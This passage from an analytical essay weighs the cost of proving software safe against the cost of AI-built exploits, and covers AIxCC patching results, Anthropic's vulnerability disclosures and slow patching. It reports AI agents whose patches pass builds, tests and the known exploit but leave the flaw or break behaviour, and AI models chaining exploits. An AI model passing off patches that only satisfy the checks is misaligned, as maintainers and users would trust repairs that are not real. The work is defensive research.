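| Part of Signal's cryptography is correct, proved by hand | $250,000 | 15 person-months at the same salary |
| A similar claim, proved with an AI tool | under $500 | press report |
| One fuzz test never crashes | about $35,000 | estimate from the length of the proof |
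| A simulated corporate network can be broken into | about $42,000 | price of all attempts, divided by successes |
| The Linux kernel has an exploitable flaw | under $2,000 | Anthropic's figure |

The estimate for a fuzz test could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Proofs about machine code repeat the same reasoning for thousands of instructions. If Claude wrote scripts to generate those parts, it used far fewer tokens per line. If Keles's figure of a billion lines is right and includes failed drafts, the average cost is more than five times higher.

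In the table, a proof about one fuzz test costs roughly 17 times as much as the kernel exploit. That ratio is less informative than it seems, because the library's maintainers, or a company that depends on it, pay for the proof only once per version. The proof protects every user of that version against every attacker, while the exploit gives access only until somebody repairs the flaw. However, the $35,000 theorem covers only one entry point of one library, while an attacker could choose any weak point in the kernel's tens of millions of lines.

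A defender who wants to report an exploit also has to pay for more than tokens. When Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to find more than 500 severe flaws in open-source software, it looked for memory errors because crashes and sanitizers make those easy to confirm. Its researchers still checked the first findings one at a time and wrote the patches by hand, and they hired outsiders to help as the number of findings grew. An attacker has no reason to do most of this work.

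Some of the hardest exploits have no published price. Root.cz's Czech report *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux* describes how an unreleased Anthropic model combined four flaws in Chrome to start an application outside the browser's sandbox when a user merely loaded a page. Anthropic ran the tests in-house, and nobody outside the company has repeated them.

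### Keeping a proof up to date

Programs change, and a proof covers only the version it was written for. The seL4 team reported in 2009 that one new system call, which combined several existing ones, took a day to design and program and less than a person-week of proof work. A change that affects many parts of a program takes far more work, because the invariants change too. According to Inc. Russia, Apple has verified its cryptographic library but has to be cautious about updating it, because the checks take so long.

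Proofs about machine code break especially easily. A new version of the compiler may put a value in a different register, so the old proof refers to the wrong place even though the source code has not changed. OSS-Verify handles an update as it handles a patch, by generating a new theorem and having Claude prove it. The cost depends on how much of the old proof Claude can reuse. Lim and colleagues note that the method does not yet reuse proofs between libraries that share code.

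The prover also changes. A tactic such as Lean's `omega` may search differently after an update and fail on a step it used to complete. A project can avoid this by staying on an old version, but then it keeps that version's bugs. For example, a project still on Lean's version of early July 2026 would be relying on a kernel that accepts a proof of `False`.

Some projects show that agents can do much of this work. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes agents proving 22 theorems about functions in a compression library's decoder, with 1,595 sessions on one function, `lzma_decode`. People decided the content of the specifications and models, and agents updated the proofs after each approved revision. The session count includes both first proofs and repairs, so it doesn't measure upkeep alone. Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard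 Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* describes thousands of proofs about the Rust language's standard library that run automatically as the library changes. Making that practical took separate work on compilation speed.

Suppose a library has nine releases a year, its first proof costs $35,000, and restoring the proof after each release costs a fraction r of that. Restoring the proof then costs $315,000 a year if r is 1, about $32,000 if r is 0.1, and about $3,000 if r is 0.01. Over a few years, r affects the total cost more than the price of the first proof does.

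Attackers also have to maintain their exploits. An exploit may depend on where data lies in memory, so a new release can break it without fixing the flaw. But the attacker can still use it against anyone who hasn't updated, whereas a defender gets no comparable benefit from a proof about last year's version.

### Memory safety from a type checker

Programmers who use a memory-safe language can establish one universal claim, that their program is memory-safe, with almost no extra work. In Rust, the compiler rejects a program in which one part could release a piece of memory while another part still uses it. A reference to a block of memory carries the block's length, and wherever the compiler can't establish in advance that an access stays inside the block, it adds a check that stops the program if the access falls outside. The language thus builds in the designer's method of making a program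 provably memory-safe.

Suppose a programmer writes the faulty buffer function in Rust, computing the end of the copy as `offset + length` and asking for the buffer's bytes from `offset` up to that end. An ordinary release build lets the 32-bit sum wrap, just as C does. With offset 200 and length 4,294,967,200, the end comes out as 104. Rust stops the program because the range ends before it begins. This happens whenever the sum wraps, since the wrapped sum is always smaller than `offset`. The leak becomes a crash, which an attacker may still use to stop the service. Rust does not prevent Bob from reading Alice's address, because those bytes are inside the buffer.

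The compiler repeats the check on every build, so upkeep takes almost no work. Programmers' main task is rewriting old C code. They also have to mark some code as `unsafe`, such as calls into C libraries, and there the compiler relies on them to follow the rules. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) shows that they often don't. AI agents found 284 defects in 16 widely used Rust packages that connect to C or C++. Of these, 225 caused undefined behaviour, which includes the memory errors that Rust is meant to exclude. The agents found another 15 defects in the Rust parts of Linux. When the agents received detailed guidance, an open model found as much as a closed one at a quarter of the cost.

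Rewriting code and proving properties of it may cover part of that gap. Runtime Verification, a company that verifies software, started with C code from Linux that had contained CVE-2024-53104, an out-of-bounds write in the driver for USB cameras. It rewrote the code in Rust and translated the Rust into Lean. It has a machine-checked proof about the core of the flaw, but the theorem about the whole parser still depends on four unproved lemmas.

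New code can take less work to prove than existing code. In one experiment, an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 took 30 minutes to write an interpreter for the 47 basic RISC-V instructions, with its specifications and Rocq proofs. The researchers then fuzzed the resulting C++ program with 98.2 million inputs over 12 hours and saw no crashes. The instruction set has a precise published description, so the agent had an unusually clear goal.

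### Removing code that attackers can reach

A defender can also make a claim about a whole region of code without examining its bugs. If no stranger's input can make a program run certain lines, no stranger can exploit a flaw in them, even one nobody has found. A single check placed early enough in the program may ensure this. Leaving the code out of the compiled program is stronger still, because then no setting can switch it on.

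TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that Anthropic applied this idea to 25 open-source projects with more than five million lines of code. Claude listed more than 17,000 configuration options, of which 3,842 related to security, and looked for needlessly exposed code. In all eleven projects that serve users who log in, people who had not logged in could reach code that should have been closed to them.

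| What Claude found | Number |
|---|---|
| Features open before login in the default configuration | 93 |
| Code that runs before the login check | 37 |
| Combinations of settings that weaken the protection before login | 61 |
| Combinations of settings that the software accepts but its documentation doesn't explain | 162 |

One combination of two settings had gone unnoticed for 21 years. The first required clients to prove their identity with a certificate. The second was supposed only to delay that check, but it turned the check off. The software accepted the combination without a warning.

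The main example is OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines. Its server ran up to 4,500 lines of experimental code for a post-quantum signature scheme before checking whether the owner had enabled the scheme, which was off by default. After Anthropic reported this, OpenSSH moved the check ahead of that code in version 10.6. According to TechRadar, clients that haven't logged in can no longer reach about 20 percent of the code.

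The formula for two competing searches gives a rough value for such a change. If there are k bugs for every factor of ten in difficulty, an attacker who searches as hard as the defender finds about k × log10(2), or 0.30k, remaining bugs. If bugs are spread evenly through the code, closing off a fifth of it cuts that to 0.24k. To get the same result by searching, the defender would have to search about 35 percent more and keep that lead as attackers search more. Like a proof, closing off code works equally well on bugs too rare for anyone's search to find.

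But Claude found the exposed code by reading, and no kernel checked its conclusions, so the claim that the remaining paths are closed is weaker than a theorem. Even if they are closed, someone with a valid or stolen login can still reach the code.

### A comparison on the same programs

Most of the prices so far are for different programs, and comparing the price of a Linux kernel exploit with that of a proof about an image decoder can't show whether exploits or proofs are cheaper. No version of a program has both an exploit and a sound proof of its safety, so researchers would need to compare the cost of exploiting flawed versions with the cost of proving their repaired successors safe.

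*Keel* (2026) comes close to making such a comparison for one program. Keel is a proved checker for safety proofs about small programs that users load into the Linux kernel, the modern counterparts of Necula and Lee's packet filters. Its developers ran Keel and an existing unproved checker on the same 64 million altered proofs, with sanitizers on. Keel never crashed, hung or misused memory, while the other checker showed several bugs, two of which only fuzzing had found. The experiment compares how well the two checkers withstand attack but not what each cost to build.

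The 123 libraries would suit a fuller test, because Claude found bugs in many of them and then proved the repaired versions. Researchers could give an attacking agent the original versions and a proving agent the repaired ones, with the same model and budget for each. They would record how many tokens the attacker needs for a first crash and for an exploit that takes control, and how many the prover needs for a theorem, counting failed attempts on both sides. Six months later, they would update every library to its current release and record how much work it takes to restore each proof and each exploit. For some libraries, they would also replace the fuzz tests with Lim and colleagues' harnesses, to measure how much more work a theorem takes when it covers every legal order of calls.

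Token counts for the 239 finished proofs would already supply part of the answer. If the proofs cost about as much as the few hundred dollars reported for Signal's cryptography, and upkeep cost a small fraction of that, projects as small as curl could afford a proof with every release. If they cost tens of thousands of dollars and had to be redone for each release, proofs would remain limited to a few libraries that large companies share, and most programs would have to rely on type checkers, smaller attack surfaces and continued searching for vulnerabilities.

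## Whether flaws are repaired before they are used

Most programs will go without a proof for years, so their users depend on someone repairing each flaw before an attacker uses it. An attacker can use a working exploit at once, while the defender has to change the program, check the change, release it and persuade people to install it.

### Two bad repairs of the buffer function

Recall the faulty check in the buffer function, `offset + length <= 4096`, and the first exploit against it, offset 4,294,967,200 with length 200. A programmer might notice that this offset lies far outside the buffer and add a condition to exclude it:

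```
if (offset < 4096 && offset + length <= 4096)
```

The exploit now fails and ordinary requests still work. But offset 200 with length 4,294,967,200 gets through, because the offset is small and the sum still wraps to 104. The repair leaves about 8.4 million of the 17.6 trillion pairs that triggered the flaw, and an attacker needs only one. A fuzzer trying a billion random pairs a second would now take about 37 minutes to hit one, up from a millisecond.

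A more cautious programmer might limit both numbers:

```
if (offset < 4096 && length < 4096 && offset + length <= 4096)
```

This is safe, since two numbers below 4,096 can't produce a sum that wraps. But it rejects a request for the whole buffer (offset 0, length 4,096), which the old function handled correctly. Tests that don't include such a request would miss the mistake.

Let P be the old program, P′ the repaired one, x₀ the known exploit, and V the set of all inputs that trigger the flaw in P. Then:

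```
the exploit fails:      ¬Bad(P′, x₀)
no variant works:       for every x in V,      ¬Bad(P′, x)
nothing else broke:     for every x not in V,  P′ and P give the same result
```

A correct repair satisfies the last two lines, both of which are universal claims. Programmers usually rerun the exploit, which checks one member of V, and then run the project's tests, which check a limited number of inputs outside V. Team Atlanta's *Ensembles of Agents for Robust and Effective Automated Patching* calls a patch "plausible" if it compiles, passes the tests and stops the known input, but acknowledges that the team cannot fully verify its correctness.

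### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The best controlled evidence on repair comes from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems to find and patch flaws without human help. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, so they knew what there was to find. Seven teams reached the August 2025 final, which ran for about 143 hours, and Team Atlanta won. Each team had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credit for language models, according to *SoK*, a study of the contest by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026).

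In AIxCC, a system proved that it had found a flaw by submitting an input that crashed the program. According to the competition's *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), the organisers judged a patch by applying it, building the program, running the functional tests, and later checking whether the crashing inputs still worked. In the semifinal, a patch had to stop only one input, which the same team had to supply. In the final, it had to stop the inputs that every team and the organisers had found. *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025), by Trail of Bits, which finished second, says the final's rule rewarded patches that fix the root cause instead of filtering out one input.

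Under the final's rules, the first bad repair of the buffer function could have passed only if no other team had submitted the swapped pair. The rules define a vulnerability by the set of known inputs that exercise it, so the contest checked repairs only against the members of V that somebody had found.

A patch earned up to six points and a crashing input up to two. Inaccurate submissions lost points. Theori had more points than Trail of Bits before penalties but finished third, because fewer than a third of its patches were accurate.

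DARPA (2024) gives the semifinal counts, and DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the final counts and the percentages for both rounds. The last row of the table was calculated by division.

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws that at least one team found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws that at least one team patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
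| Patched flaws as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |

The 77 and 61 percent that Epp cites are based on DARPA's first count of 70 planted flaws, which DARPA later corrected to 63. DARPA's announcement describes the 68 percent as a share of the flaws that teams identified, but the 43 patched flaws are 68 percent of all 63 planted flaws and 80 percent of the 54 that teams found.

Most of the improvement came from finding more flaws. Once a team had found a flaw, the chance that somebody patched it rose only from about two-thirds to four-fifths. The rounds used different programs and rules, so the comparison is rough.

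Real flaws were harder to repair. The finalists also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11. CyberScoop reports that all 11 were in Java programs, and that the teams patched none of the six in C. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, 12 of which the teams had patched.

### Patches that pass every check and are wrong

Zhang and colleagues tested how often the automatic checks accept a bad patch. They gave the planted flaws to two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and a simpler one called MultiRetrieval, using language models from 2025. Experts then read every patch that built, stopped the crash and passed the tests. Of the 53 that passed from Claude Code, the experts judged 20 wrong (38 percent), and of MultiRetrieval's 57, they judged 26 wrong (46 percent). Among the more accurate finalists in the contest itself, 16 to 21 percent of patches were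 wrong. Several of the researchers belong to Team Atlanta, but these figures include its own system's errors.

The wrong patches broke both universal claims:

| Program | What the patch did | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mongoose, a networking library | Changed the source files named in the crash report | A merged copy of the same code kept the flaw |
| PDFBox, which reads PDF files | Capped the number of times a loop could run | The cause of the endless loop remained |
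| libavif, an image library | Stopped the crash | Colours at edges came out wrong |
| Commons Compress, which unpacks archives | Turned relative links into absolute paths | Unpacked links no longer matched the originals |
| systemd, which starts and manages Linux services | Removed a call that frees memory | The program leaked memory |

Nobody patched seven of the Java flaws, four of which were endless loops. Patching systems start from a report of where the program crashed, and a program that hangs gives them little information.

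Team Atlanta's account of its own system, *ATLANTIS* (2025), shows the same gap. The system produced plausible patches for 42 flaws, and 31 of its patches were correct. (One patch can repair several flaws, so the two counts aren't exactly comparable.)

Further testing helps. Shellphish, another finalist, fuzzed each patched program for five minutes and submitted no wrong patches, although it also filtered its patches strictly and scored on fewer flaws. Five minutes of random testing would have about a 13 percent chance of exposing the first bad repair of the buffer function. A fuzzer that mutates the known exploit would probably do better.

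A system can also repair variants of a flaw that it never triggered. Five of the planted flaws were the same mistake in different parts of one large function in shadowsocks, a program for getting around internet censorship. Three teams' systems patched some of these without a crashing input, because some of the systems recognised the pattern and fixed every instance.

Newer models are better at repairing flaws, but still not reliable. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) describes a test of ten combinations of agent software and model on 63 crashes from the final. Vaughan's *PatchFusion and the Pass@k-to-Pass@1 Problem* (2026) reports that the best combination repaired about 71 percent correctly and that groups of three agents consistently beat single agents.

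Two other tests suggest that such scores depend heavily on how strictly someone checks. Vaughan's *PatchBench* (2026), a summary of a September benchmark, reports that checking only that the known exploit fails inflates the success rate by a factor of 1.83 on average. An agent that seems to fix 55 percent of flaws would then really fix about 30 percent. About one fix in four was a developer's patch that the model had memorised, which won't help with a new flaw. EnGenious' *Your AI Agent Says the Vulnerability Is Fixed* (2026) reports that the password-manager company 1Password collected 6,080 patches from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and more than half did not fully fix the flaw. The patches all concerned the same six flaws, so a different six could give quite a different rate.

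A machine-checked proof can settle both universal claims where producing one is practical. Claude's proofs partly did this for the programs it patched in the OSS-Fuzz study.

### Anthropic's disclosures to maintainers

Writing a patch takes a machine little time. In the AI Cyber Challenge, teams submitted patches after 45 minutes on average. Getting real maintainers to accept and release one takes much longer, as Anthropic's record of the flaws its Claude models have found in open-source software shows. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals as of 2 November:

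| Stage | Findings | What the number includes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude suspected a flaw | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspicion, before anyone sorted them |
| An outside security firm reviewed it | 6,376 | Findings that one of six firms tried to reproduce |
| The firm judged it real | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| A maintainer received a report | 5,087 | 1,862 after a firm's review and 3,225 directly from Anthropic |
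| The maintainer replied | 3,635 | Any response to the report |
| The maintainer patched it | 629 | Patches that Anthropic knows about |

The 94.2 percent figure applies only to the one-sixth of candidates that the firms reviewed. Anthropic sends serious-looking findings first, and the rest may contain more false alarms. The figure also includes duplicates of known bugs and real bugs that maintainers may decline to fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the code. The 3,225 direct reports had no outside review, so some may be false.

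Patches exist for 12 percent of reported flaws, but many of the other reports are recent. Finders usually keep a flaw private for 90 days or until a patch exists, and many maintainers are still within that period. Anthropic also warns that patches take a long time to create and that people may not have installed the existing ones.

On 22 May the number of patched flaws was 97, so maintainers have since patched about three a day. At that rate, the 4,458 reported flaws without a known patch would take nearly four years to clear. Over roughly the same period, the list of candidates grew by about 90 a day from the 23,019 that Help Net Security reported in May. The two totals may not cover exactly the same searches, and Anthropic revises its counts. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), some of November's totals were lower than October's, mainly because many reported findings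 turned out to be duplicates.

Human work limits how fast flaws are repaired even before a maintainer hears of them. Anthropic calls independent review the slowest step in disclosure, and it has confirmed many bugs that it hasn't yet had the capacity to report. An attacker who finds the same flaws with a similar model doesn't face this delay. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind the leading models, they should match the April version of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, when most of the flaws Anthropic has reported remain unpatched.

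### What a published fix tells attackers

A fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Anyone can read the changes to an open-source program, and attackers can compare the old and new versions of a closed-source one. In the buffer function, the correct repair replaces a sum with a subtraction. An attacker who sees that change can easily infer that the sum can wrap, which is enough to write an exploit. The fix for a more complicated memory error reveals less, but it still points to the faulty lines.

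Turning a flaw into an exploit used to take skilled people about three weeks on average, according to a 2017 study by Ablon and Bogart cited in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025). Claude Mythos 5.1 nearly always managed much the same step in Anthropic's Firefox benchmark, but it started from crashes, and a published fix doesn't always come with a crash.

Attacks on real systems have also sped up. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, estimated that the average time between a patch and the first known attack using the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. AI is unlikely to explain that fall, because the models of 2023 were poor at writing exploits. The average covers only flaws that attackers used, which are a minority.

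The table below shows how many days an organisation is exposed, depending on how long it takes to install a patch and how long attackers need to prepare an exploit. It assumes that attackers start when the patch appears.

| Organisation installs the patch after | Exploit ready after 21 days | After 7 days | After 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0 days exposed | 0 | 2 |
| 14 days | 0 | 7 | 13 |
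| 90 days | 69 | 83 | 89 |

Faster exploits matter most for organisations that patch within two weeks. These organisations used to be safe and are now exposed for most of that time. Organisations that wait 90 days were already exposed for more than two months, and if they escaped harm, it was because nobody attacked them.

### Organisations that patch late

Murphy and Stone use "trailing-edge" for organisations like the last one, which run old software, have few security staff and install updates slowly. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of UK businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 40 percent used two-factor authentication. Practice can differ from policy, since some programs update themselves and some businesses ignore their own rules. But even a business that keeps to a two-week rule could be too late for an exploit that takes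 five days.

They argue that this neglect made some economic sense while skilled attackers were scarce. Like Zhuo and colleagues, Murphy and Stone expect AI to make attacks on minor targets worthwhile, which threatens organisations that patch late. They also expect AI to make exploits appear sooner, which threatens organisations that patch fairly promptly.

Murphy and Stone also object to a common argument about attack and defence. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in a 2019 paper that extra investment on both sides favours attackers at first and defenders later, once defenders can find nearly every flaw. Murphy and Stone reply that the investment helps only the organisations that make it. The model of two searches has the same weakness. The defender's search has not yet helped an organisation that hasn't installed the patch, and the published fix may have helped the attacker.

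Murphy and Stone wrote before the 2026 models appeared, and they forecast from costs rather than measuring how many more attacks such companies now suffer. Companies tend to spend much more on security after a successful attack, so their exposure might shrink, but only after a good deal of damage.

### Software that nobody can patch

Some software will never receive a fix. Schneier's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* points to internet-connected devices such as refrigerators and security cameras, and to old industrial software in power grids and pipelines. Often no security team maintains this software, and some of it can't accept updates. Large organisations delay updates to test them first, because an update might break a system they depend on.

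Schneier is unsure whether AI will patch flaws as easily as it finds them, because patching needs a broader understanding of the program. He suggests that AI could speed up testing by trying updates on a generated copy of the customer's system. Customers might also repair software themselves, but vendors control the timing of patches, so licence agreements would have to change. A commenter on his essay adds that safety-critical industries can't install fixes immediately, because their rules require a lengthy process first.

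When nobody can change the program, Schneier proposes scanning its inputs and blocking attacks before they reach it. For the buffer function, a filter in front of the server could drop any request whose true sum exceeds 4,096, which would work as well as a correct repair. Like a patch, the filter must satisfy two universal claims, that it blocks every variant and that it lets every legitimate request through. It must also be able to read the two numbers, so it fails if they are encrypted when they reach it.

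### Code with a proof before release

If a developer proves before release that a program is memory-safe, nobody has to rush to patch memory errors in it, and attackers can't learn of such errors by studying the patches. Suppose that a library without a proof needs ten memory-safety fixes a year and an organisation installs each one 90 days late. On average, it would have about 2.5 known, unpatched flaws at any moment. If the organisation also installed a proved version of the library 90 days late, it would have no known, unpatched memory-safety flaws in the library after that, as long as each later release came with a proof.

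Organisations still have to install the proved version once, and those that patch slowly will probably install it late. Murphy and Stone accept that AI may bring formal verification to some well-equipped companies, but say that most are not in that position. Flaws outside the proved property still need ordinary patches.

For a device that can't accept updates, a proof has to come before the sale. Proofs are especially valuable for such devices because the manufacturer can't fix flaws later, but they don't help with cameras and pipeline controllers that are already in use. Schneier similarly expects AI to favour defenders for new software and thinks the outcome for existing software is less clear.

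### Following each flaw from discovery to attack

To find out whether defenders usually repair flaws before attackers use them, researchers would need six dates for each of many flaws: when someone found it, when the maintainer learned of it, when a patch came out, when half of the affected systems had installed the patch, when a working exploit first existed, and when someone first used the flaw in an attack.

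Some of these dates are already recorded. Anthropic's public ledger lists 7,349 findings. For each one, it first shows only a hash that commits Anthropic to the details, then adds the discovery date once the maintainer has a report. It also records patch dates. Vendors whose software reports its version, such as browser makers, could supply installation dates. The date of the first attack is hardest to get because many victims never notice. The date of the first exploit is nearly as hard to get because attackers don't announce it.

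The analysis would have to include flaws that are still unpatched. If researchers averaged only over patched ones, a flaw reported in October would count only if someone fixed it within weeks, so maintainers would look faster than they are. Statisticians handle this by treating the time an unpatched flaw has been open as a minimum for its repair time, as medical researchers do with the survival times of patients who are still alive when a study ends.

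A second study could test the patches. Researchers could take several hundred released fixes and give an attacking agent the same budget for each to find a variant of the original exploit that still works. They could then use the share of fixes that fail to correct the patch dates in the first study, because a flaw isn't repaired on the day the maintainer says it is if a variant of the exploit still works.
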